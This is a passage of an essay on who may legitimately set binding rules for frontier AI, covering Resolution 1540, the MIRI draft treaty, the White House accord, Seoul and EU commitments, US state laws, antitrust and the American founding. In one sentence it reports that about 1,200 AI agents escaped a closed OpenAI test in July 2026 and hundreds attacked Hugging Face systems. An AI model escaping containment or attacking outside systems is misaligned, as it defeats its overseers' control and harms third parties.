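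The UN Security Council usually acts on a particular crisis, but Resolution 1540, which it passed unanimously in April 2004, imposed general duties with no end date. It ordered all states to adopt and enforce laws that stop non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. This gave countries that had refused to join the weapons treaties legal duties on some of the same subjects.

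Several governments objected during the debate. Pakistan, then a Council member, questioned whether 15 states should legislate for the rest, though it voted in favour. India, which was not a member, said it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not joined. Critics also pointed out that the resolution did not restrict the permanent members' own nuclear weapons. Supporters replied that a treaty would have taken years and left gaps, and that each state could still write its own laws. Stefan Talmon, in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), accepted that the Council may impose general duties, but only to maintain peace and security and only in proportion to the threat.

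A resolution on AI could copy this design and order every state to stop companies from starting uninspected runs above a threshold. That would cover most of today's leading developers. But if it applied only to non-state actors, a government could avoid it by running the project itself.

A second way a treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty is by becoming customary law. A compute threshold would have difficulty doing so. In 1969 the International Court of Justice held that the practice behind a new customary rule should include the states whose interests it specially affects, which here would mean the United States and China. A state that persistently objects while the rule is forming can also usually exempt itself. Even a peremptory (*jus cogens*) norm needs acceptance by the international community of states as a whole. The usual examples are the bans on genocide, slavery and aggression,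 and no limit on AI training is close to that status.

One existing customary rule may already help. It requires states to take reasonable care to prevent activities on their territory from seriously harming other states. The Court held in 2010 that this can require an environmental assessment before a risky industrial project begins. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the Court said that a state outside the climate treaties still has customary duties. It added that if such a state does not cooperate with the treaty parties in an equivalent way, the state has the full burden of showing that its policies meet those duties.

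Lawyers could make a similar argument about AI. The 41st state would not have to obey the treaty's threshold, but it would have to show that it had taken comparable care, for example by testing models and reporting accidents. No international court has applied the rule to a training run, and a state outside the treaty would reply that a speculative danger is unlike smoke crossing a border. Still, this duty seems to me too useful for the drafters of an AI treaty to ignore.

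### "Reasonable measures" in the MIRI draft

MIRI has published two versions of its treaty, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the longer wording on non-parties. It appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Article I requires each party not to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) and to prevent its development within the party's own jurisdiction. Each party must also "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" to dissuade and prevent non-parties from developing ASI. MIRI's *Summary* of the November 2025 version quotes nearly the same words and explains that signatories need not themselves enforce the ban on non-signatories.

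Because of the word "or", a party can comply by not interfering. If the United States imposed sanctions on a non-party, Norway could join the sanctions or do nothing, but it could not help the non-party evade them. Under other, stricter articles in the website version, parties may not sell AI chips to non-parties without authorisation, which the treaty's agency would normally refuse.

The authority a state needs for a "reasonable measure" depends on the measure. A state generally needs no authority over an outsider to refuse it chips or visas. But a state that breaks a trade agreement to put pressure on the outsider normally has to show that the outsider first broke a legal duty. The outsider cannot have breached a treaty it never joined, so the state would have to rely on another duty, such as the customary duty to prevent harm.

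Force is much harder to justify. Article XII of the website version allows "Protective Actions" against parties and non-parties alike, including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article preserves the right "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend it to imminent attacks. A training run is not an armed attack, and it might produce a dangerous system months later or never. In 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel said Iraq would use to make weapons.

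The parties would also agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. That promise cannot remove the outsider's legal protection, because the outsider did not make it. It could also void the whole treaty, because the Vienna Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, and lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as such a norm. The drafters could avoid this by limiting Article XII to force that the Charter already permits, but the article would then add little legal authority.

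MIRI's *Summary* mentions Chapter VII as a precedent for lawful military action. But under Chapter VII the Security Council decides whether to act, while under Article XII a single party may act on "credible evidence" and the treaty's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. In the November 2025 version, that council initially consists of the United States and China and decides unanimously, so it would be unlikely to condemn an action by either of them. The website version has a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority and would be a more credible judge.

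### What governments said in September 2026

The leaders' Call of 21 September claimed no public authority over anyone. The institution it suggested would convene states, set standards and "enable verification", according to the text published by the President of Finland. Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22 signatories. Russia was also absent, so the Call began without any permanent member of the Security Council.

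Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA normally inspects nuclear sites under agreements with the states concerned and can report violations to the Security Council. An AI agency on this model would therefore need states' consent to gain access and would depend on the Council to compel them.

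Two days later, at a Security Council session France convened, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked governments for international safeguards. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that companies could not be left to prevent a disaster on their own, and promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20 (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared the task to the early regulation of nuclear technology.

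Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, replied that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". He said that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people, according to News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he did support cooperation to share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, but also said that countries should be free to choose their AI technology, according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*.

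Kratsios's democratic argument works well for rules with only domestic effects, but it does not explain why American voters should decide how much danger Kenyans must accept from an American training run. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same session that the race between developers "threatens every nation", as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported. The United States could also later cite its speech as evidence that it had objected to any new customary rule from the start.

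The supporters of the Call have continued without the two leading AI powers. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), and Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* adds that experts from interested states will discuss possible international mechanisms. In November, six countries and ten AI companies backed a separate declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Its signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither the United States nor China signed.

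### Who would decide for everyone?

Powerful states could present their own interests as public authority. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, citing earlier Security Council resolutions and weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Other countries could find evidence of a secret training run just as hard to check as the claims about Iraq's weapons. Even an honest limit might favour the states that proposed it. MIRI's *Summary* estimates that by 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the draft's ceiling, and Scher and colleagues intend existing AI to remain available. Countries that already had such models could keep using them, while latecomers could not train comparable ones.

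Supporters can answer that the MIRI draft would also stop American and Chinese companies from advancing, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of the American lead as a drawback. A rule that restrains the states that wrote it is less suspicious than Resolution 1540, which did not restrict the permanent members' arsenals. The enforcers should not be the only judges of the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane proposed in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) that states that want to use preventive force should present their case to others beforehand and accept an impartial review afterwards, with penalties if their claims proved false. This would discourage abuse, though it is doubtful that anyone could enforce the penalties against a superpower.

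People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues regard a 10% chance of extinction as intolerable, and few would argue with that. The dispute is over whether a particular training run carries a 10% chance, a one-in-a-million chance or none, and how to weigh that risk against the benefit of curing diseases with better AI, which might be possible. A poor country could reasonably accept more risk than a rich one for the same medicine.

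That is a good reason to let countries make different choices about risks to themselves, but not to let the boldest government choose for everyone. Still, a ban also burdens people who did not choose it, so an institution should have to show why a limit is necessary and allow clearly safe uses. The website version of the MIRI draft includes such exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, with the approval of two thirds of the Executive Council.

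The veto is harder to get around because the two states with the most advanced AI developers can each block any Security Council decision against themselves. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, and the same states can veto any Charter amendment to change this. The General Assembly can recommend action when a veto blocks the Council, but it cannot order sanctions or bind states to a training limit.

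One reply is that no voting rule could safely force a nuclear power to stop a training run, so its agreement is necessary in any case. If the United States and China first accepted a limit, and no other permanent member objected, the Security Council could extend it to everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition to bring in nearly all other states through persuasion, benefits or sanctions. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, recommends that middle powers meanwhile build arrangements that the United States and China can join later. Either way, public authority would mainly bind weaker states, since the strongest would still be bound only by their own consent.

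Matthias Spielkamp, director of the civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, said that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws rather than wait, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This needs no authority over other states, and could restrain most of today's leading developers much sooner than a world agreement would. It would not stop a laboratory in the 41st country if the laboratory sold nothing abroad and had its government's support.

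## What binds AI companies that sign a shared pledge?

Companies cannot make treaties, so even a binding deal between a company and a government is not a treaty. In 1933, after Britain had taken Iran's dispute with a British oil company to the League of Nations, Iran granted the company a concession. When Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, Britain argued that the concession was also an agreement between the two states. The International Court of Justice held in 1952 that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company.

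A company's duties on AI come from its own promise, a contract or public law. Suppose a company promises publicly not to start a training run above a set size without an inspection. Customers, staff and investors can criticize the company for breaking the promise but usually cannot sue, and the company can change the promise by publishing a new version. If the company signs a contract with an inspectorate, each side can sue the other for a breach, and neither can change the terms alone. People who might be endangered by an uninspected run normally cannot sue, because they are not parties to the contract. If a legislature enacts the rule, a regulator or prosecutor enforces it, and the company can lobby against an amendment but cannot veto it.

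Governments sometimes combine a company's consent with legal power. Connor Martin used to negotiate agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The companies agreed to the terms, but a statute gave the committee power over their deals and required each agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Martin applied the same standard to the White House accord and found nothing in the accord that legally compels the companies that signed it to change what they do.

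### The White House accord

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is one page long and has 308 words, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

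The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the accord's text, which adds detail to the four "layers of controls and audits" outlined earlier. The internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems. The internal team should check the controls and fix problems. An independent board committee should receive reports from that team and from an independent outside auditor, and make sure the company fixes what they find.

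The hacking clause addresses a recent problem. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a closed OpenAI test in July 2026, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Martin points out that the companies only "believe" they "should" adopt the four layers, and that no government lawyer would accept those words because nobody could prove a breach. The word "will" appears once, where the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This reading is slightly too harsh, because the signatories do make a vague promise near the end, where they call the controls critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

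The accord is probably not a contract, because the government promised nothing in return and the terms are too loose for a court to apply. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes that it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they will use. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Trump called it "morally binding" while praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing", so he seems to have meant that they would judge their own compliance and face no penalty under the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

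The published wording does not explain how the signatories may change the accord or leave it. A company could presumably announce, without advance notice, that it no longer followed the accord. It is also unclear whether a new version would need the agreement of all six companies, and whether it would need Trump's as well. This is a large omission for a document that Trump compared to a constitution.

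The parties have already added to the accord without amending it. On 3 December 2026 the six companies, with SpaceX now standing in for xAI, met the administration's "Super Intelligence Force" and agreed to deadlines. By 31 December each will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that these pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. But outsiders will at least be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor.

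The dates could also matter legally. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, can treat a company's broken public commitment as a deceptive business practice. This gives some legal force to a promise that has none of its own. The FTC would have a much easier case if a company broke a promise to hire an auditor by 31 December than if it broke a promise to have "robust" controls.

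The FTC offers only a limited remedy. It would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. For a first deception, it often obtains only an order about future conduct, with fines if the company breaks the order. The FTC is the main enforcer of the promises, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the body that negotiated the promises' dates. Even so, the FTC is already investigating several of the companies, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) expects it to compel documents and testimony from executives.

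### How companies revised their Seoul promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, signed an earlier pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds.

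Compliance was uneven. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). xAI produced only a draft in time for the Paris summit, then missed its own deadline for a final version by about three months. No one had authority to penalise a late company or reject an inadequate framework.

Companies then revised their frameworks on their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's original policy of 2023 had committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. Anthropic went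 further than OpenAI in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the promise to do so regardless of what competitors did. The company argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

That argument may be correct, and a company that could never revise its framework would be stuck with the mistakes of 2023. But the people who relied on the old promise had no part in changing it. Normally, a person who receives a promise can insist on it or release the person who made it. The companies made their promises to the public, so in practice each company decided for itself when its promise no longer applied.

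### The EU code: a voluntary text with a law behind it

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that refuse to sign still have the duties it covers. Those duties come from the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the European market. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only the most capable models. Following the code is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show the European Commission that they comply by some other adequate means.

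More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta later signed the White House accord, which left compliance to its own judgement, whereas a regulator would use the code. Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the accord. A signature is therefore a poor guide to how much regulation a company accepts in general.

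Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaching the Act, by up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount, so signing has some legal value even though it is voluntary.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with comments from more than a thousand companies, academics, civil-society groups and others. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office encourages and facilitates revision of the code, particularly as technical standards emerge. The Act gives signatories no vote or veto over a new text, but a company that dislikes it can try to prove compliance in another way. The underlying duties can be changed only by EU legislation, or by the Commission using powers that the legislation gives it.

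The code also addresses the problem that the Seoul promises exposed. A company that signs the safety chapter still writes its own safety framework and may update it, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The AI Office therefore learns quickly when a company weakens its framework, and can ask whether it still satisfies the Act.

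### State laws that need no signature

Three American states bind AI developers by law, without needing their consent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heaviest duties are for those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

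California's SB 53 leaves much of the framework's content to the company. A large developer must follow the framework it has published, but it can weaken that framework without anyone's permission. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the law had existed in 2024, it would have forced the companies that had not yet published frameworks to do so, but it would not have stopped the revisions by OpenAI and Anthropic.

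New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) mentions that California has since passed laws to validate AI auditors. If the auditors are competent, these laws will supply much of what the accord lacks.

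This is ordinary domestic public authority. SB 53 applies to Meta whether or not the company consents, just as hygiene inspections apply to restaurants. The law's authority comes from an elected legislature with recognised power over business in the state, and no world AI institution yet has an equivalent. Californians can vote out the legislators who wrote it, and Congress could override all three laws. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, shares many principles with the accord and the state laws, including outside evaluation.

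### When rivals agree to slow down

Anthropic's revised policy reflects a problem that one company's promise cannot solve. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to less careful rivals. In a July 2026 statement, employees of several leading laboratories described an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If the companies slowed down together, none would lose its place to another. But antitrust law, which protects competition, normally forbids competitors from agreeing to do less.

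On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow the development of its most advanced models until safety research could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a California federal court on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but they object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint".

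The plaintiffs will need to prove an agreement, and four executives praising an idea in public is fairly weak evidence of one. If the companies settled on a common pace, their position would be much worse. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful and said that such arguments belonged with Congress. Defending a joint slowdown on the grounds that racing is dangerous seems uncomfortably close to the society's argument.

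Much safety cooperation does not raise this problem. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signs of an attack and defences against it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing vulnerabilities, but notes that it does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. According to Holland & Knight, a 1984 statute on joint research also helps only in part. The first step in Amodei's plan, giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems, requires no agreement between rivals.

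Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. That is reassuring about sharing test results, but it leaves open whether a company may agree with its rivals to postpone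 a training run.

The accord makes the antitrust problem more awkward, because the only thing the companies said they "will" do is meet regularly. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly suggest that federal enforcers would not take action. Subscribers and state attorneys general could still bring their own cases. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid the problem, since each company would be following the law rather than an agreement with its competitors. American companies may also lobby together for such a law without breaching antitrust rules, even if the law would benefit them commercially.

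### Are pledges useful?

Pledges can take effect sooner than laws. The six companies accepted dates for hiring auditors about nine weeks after signing the accord, and those auditors should be in place more than a year before Illinois requires any audit. The EU gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models more than five years after the first proposal for its AI Act. A weak measure adopted early may be more useful than a strong one adopted later, because training methods can become obsolete in months.

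Companies also know things that legislators do not. Mehta, who used to work on AI policy at Google, noted that company staff often see more advanced models than the public does, and that many of them worry about the risks. This is a good reason to involve companies in writing rules, but others can be involved too. The EU code drew on company expertise while critics and independent researchers commented on the drafts.

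American pledges have been much more closed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the leading companies in August 2026 to discuss a voluntary framework for frontier models, then kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, Musk described the September accord as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading only its own. The accord provides for independent auditors rather than rivals, but a company that can choose and dismiss its auditor still has a good deal of influence over the result.

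A pledge can also become the basis for a law. The accord's signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Legislators could see which controls worked before making them compulsory. AI Central, however, argues that all six companies already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so the accord required almost nothing new of them, while a law built on it would impose the full cost of compliance on smaller competitors. The concern is reasonable, but the effect on those competitors would depend on how legislators write the law. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Congress could do the same.

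## What gives founders the right to write the rules?

Congress could turn the White House accord into law because the US Constitution gives it the power to legislate. The Constitution took effect because nine states ratified it, as Article VII required, but Article VII had no legal force until they did. Every founding text has this problem, because nobody can make the first rules under those same rules. An AI treaty might let two thirds of its parties change a compute threshold, but its drafters could not have relied on that clause to adopt it.

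Existing law helps only a little. The Vienna Convention's two-thirds rule covers how a conference adopts a treaty text, but not which states are invited or who prepares the first draft, and those choices can determine most of the outcome.

### Constituent power

The classic discussion of this problem is *What Is the Third Estate?*, a pamphlet that the French priest Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès published in January 1789. King Louis XVI had summoned the Estates-General, an old assembly in which the clergy, the nobility and the commoners traditionally had one vote each. The two privileged orders could therefore outvote the commoners, although Sieyès put their combined number at fewer than 200,000 people in a country of some 25 million. The orders disagreed about how to vote, and the assembly could not settle the question by a vote because it had no agreed way to hold one.

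Sieyès answered by distinguishing two kinds of power. Constituent power is the power to create a constitution. Constituted powers, such as those of a legislature or a court, exist only because a constitution creates them, so the bodies that hold them cannot rewrite the terms of their own power. Only the nation can do that, and since the nation exists before any constitution, no earlier procedure binds it. Millions of people cannot meet in one place, so they appoint special representatives to write the constitution. In June 1789 the commoners' deputies adopted Sieyès's motion and declared themselves the National Assembly.

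Those deputies claimed to speak for the whole nation, though voters had sent them to speak for one order. Sieyès's theory works only if the nation already exists and somebody can identify it. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings raised this problem in 1956, when writing about self-government: "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". In a world AI agreement, constituent power might belong to states, their peoples, or everyone whom a dangerous training run could harm. No assembly represents this last group, so anyone who claims to act for humanity is self-appointed.

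### Four ways to justify a founding

Founders can appeal to the actual consent of the members. If every state governed by a charter has accepted it, none can complain that others imposed it. But founders choose whom to ask. Nine like-minded governments could agree unanimously on an AI charter within weeks, but the other 184 members of the United Nations might have to live with whatever the nine decided to build.

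Hypothetical consent is what people would accept under fair conditions, whether or not anyone has asked them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their wealth, talents or social position. They then hold a constitutional convention, where they learn general facts about their society but still not their own place in it. Delegates to an AI convention of this kind would not know whether they represented the United States or Kenya. They would probably accept a limit on dangerous training runs and refuse to give one country permanent control.

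The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose the owner of a painting, not knowing its value, would have sold it for $100 on Monday. Nobody can force the owner to sell at that price on Wednesday, once the owner knows its value. Rawls's thought experiment can still help show that a charter's terms are fair, which was his main purpose, but it cannot show that these particular founders had a right to impose them.

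A fair and open drafting process may also justify the founders' authority, and they can start it before anyone has agreed to anything. People who will live under the charter can see drafts, object and propose changes. But somebody has to design the process, and their authority to do so also needs justifying. People may also reject the result. In 2021 Chileans elected a constitutional convention of 155 members, with nearly equal numbers of men and women and 17 seats for indigenous peoples. The next year, 62% of voters rejected its draft. The American convention of 1787, by contrast, met behind closed doors and produced a constitution that is still in force.

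That record suggests a fourth justification, which is that people come to accept an institution because it works. If Hume was right that most governments began by force, very few would have authority today without some such argument. However, founders cannot use it on the first day, and the institution's own power may produce the acceptance. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that acceptance should not count if it was produced by the coercive power it is meant to justify. An organisation that controlled the most capable AI could fail this test, because it might be able to persuade or pressure almost anyone.

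### How one state could stop the other twelve

The founders of the United States had an extra difficulty, since the agreement they were replacing already had a rule for changing it. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, took effect on 1 March 1781. Article XIII allowed a change only if Congress agreed to it and the legislature of every state confirmed it.

Congress could not tax. It had printed money to pay for much of the war against Britain, and after that money lost its value, Congress depended on payments from the states. On 3 February 1781 it asked them for the power to levy a 5% duty on most imports to pay off the war debt. CSAC's *Grant of Power to Collect Import Duties, 3 February 1781* (2024), from a centre for constitutional history at the University of Wisconsin, explains that this began as an ordinary request. Congress had even said that the duty could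 start without the approval of any state whose legislature could not meet because of the war. When the Articles of Confederation took effect less than a month later, the request became an amendment that all thirteen states had to ratify. By the autumn of 1782 only Rhode Island had not done so. Congress failed to persuade it, and in December Virginia withdrew its ratification.

Congress tried again in April 1783 with a milder plan that limited the duty to 25 years and let the states appoint the collectors. The resolution, reproduced in CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), required every state to accept before any of it took effect, although a majority in Congress could later agree to revoke it. This time New York, which earned a good income from its own port, was the last to hold out, and its refusal in February 1787 ended the plan. According to Johnson's *Impost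 Begat Convention*, the quarrel over this duty set the framework for New York's debate on the Constitution the following year.

By then a larger reform was under way. Delegates from five states had met at Annapolis in September 1786 and called for a wider convention. Congress endorsed one "for the sole and express purpose of revising" the Articles, expecting that any changes would need its own approval and that of the states. Rhode Island refused to send anyone. Delegates from the other states met in Philadelphia from May to September 1787 and wrote a new constitution instead of revising the Articles. Under Article VII, it would take effect among the ratifying states once special conventions in nine of the thirteen had approved it. New Hampshire became the ninth in June 1788. Rhode Island did not ratify until May 1790.

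### Madison's defence

James Madison, a leading figure at the convention, defended its conduct in two of the newspaper essays now known as *The Federalist*. In *Federalist, no. 40*, published on 18 January 1788, he argued that the convention's instructions contained both an end, a government adequate to the country's needs, and a means, changes to the Articles. He added that if the two conflicted, the delegates should sacrifice the means. This argument would justify too much, because nearly every mandate includes a purpose. By the same reasoning, diplomats sent to revise a compute threshold for the sake of public safety could agree to create a world government.

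Madison admitted that the convention had departed from its instructions in one respect, by replacing the approval of all the state legislatures with the approval of the people in nine states. He argued that it was absurd to let one state decide the fate of twelve. In the fight over the import duty, he wrote, a majority within one sixtieth of the American people had defeated the other fifty-nine sixtieths. This is a strong argument against unanimity, but it does not justify a threshold of nine states. By the 1790 census, the nine smallest of the thirteen states together had less than half the population. The small states had also accepted the Articles when they gave each state a veto, and they lost that veto without agreeing to give it up.

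Five days later, Madison's *The Federalist 43* appealed to "the absolute necessity of the case" and the principle of self-preservation. Constituting America, an American civic-education group, calls this unvarnished pragmatism with no constitutional support. But necessity can excuse breaking a rule if the danger is serious and the lawful route has failed. Two defeated amendments in six years are decent evidence that the lawful route had failed. It is less clear how serious the danger was. The historian Merrill Jensen argued in *The New Nation* (1950) that the country was recovering from the war much better than the Constitution's supporters claimed.

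Madison also suggested in his essay, with a cautious "perhaps", that the Articles were only a treaty, and that when one party breaches any article of a treaty, the others may declare the whole treaty void. States had broken the Articles many times. Modern law is stricter, since Article 60 of the Vienna Convention requires a material breach and the unanimous agreement of the other parties before they can end the treaty altogether. Few people seem to have found the argument convincing even in 1787, and Rakove (1999) accepts in *The Super-Legality of the Constitution* that Madison failed to persuade the other framers.

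Madison's best argument was popular approval. In the earlier essay, he wrote that the convention had only given advice, and that its plan was worth no more than the paper it was written on unless the people approved it. Their approval would "blot out all antecedent errors and irregularities". He added that a whole people cannot act together spontaneously, so somebody without authority has to make the first proposal. Sieyès made a similar argument a year later, but Madison gives the founders a more modest role.

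Scholars disagree about how much popular approval achieved. The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman called the founding "flagrantly illegal" and held that it gained legitimacy through a series of political victories. Rakove, a historian, thinks this misses a legal improvement. Most of the first state constitutions had come from wartime assemblies that never submitted them to the voters, and only state legislatures had ratified the Articles. Any later legislature could therefore argue that its own laws had equal standing. Massachusetts had found a better method by 1780, having an elected convention write its constitution and town meetings approve it. The framers asked elected conventions to approve the new Constitution, which gave it a stronger claim to be supreme law than the Articles had.

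That explains why the framers used conventions instead of legislatures. It doesn't explain why they required only nine states to approve, since they could have required approval from conventions in all thirteen. Rakove accepts that the choice was partly expedient, because Rhode Island would have blocked any plan that needed every state. The popular approval also had a much larger gap. Nearly 700,000 people were enslaved in 1790, and they had no vote on a text that prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Almost no women could vote either.

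The founders' best defence is that the Constitution bound no state until its own convention ratified it. Madison wrote that the ratifying states would still owe justice to the others, though he declined to say much about what that required. In practice, the holdouts had poor alternatives to ratifying. The union they had joined in 1781 no longer existed, and in May 1790 the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island. Rhode Island's convention ratified the Constitution that month by 34 votes to 32.

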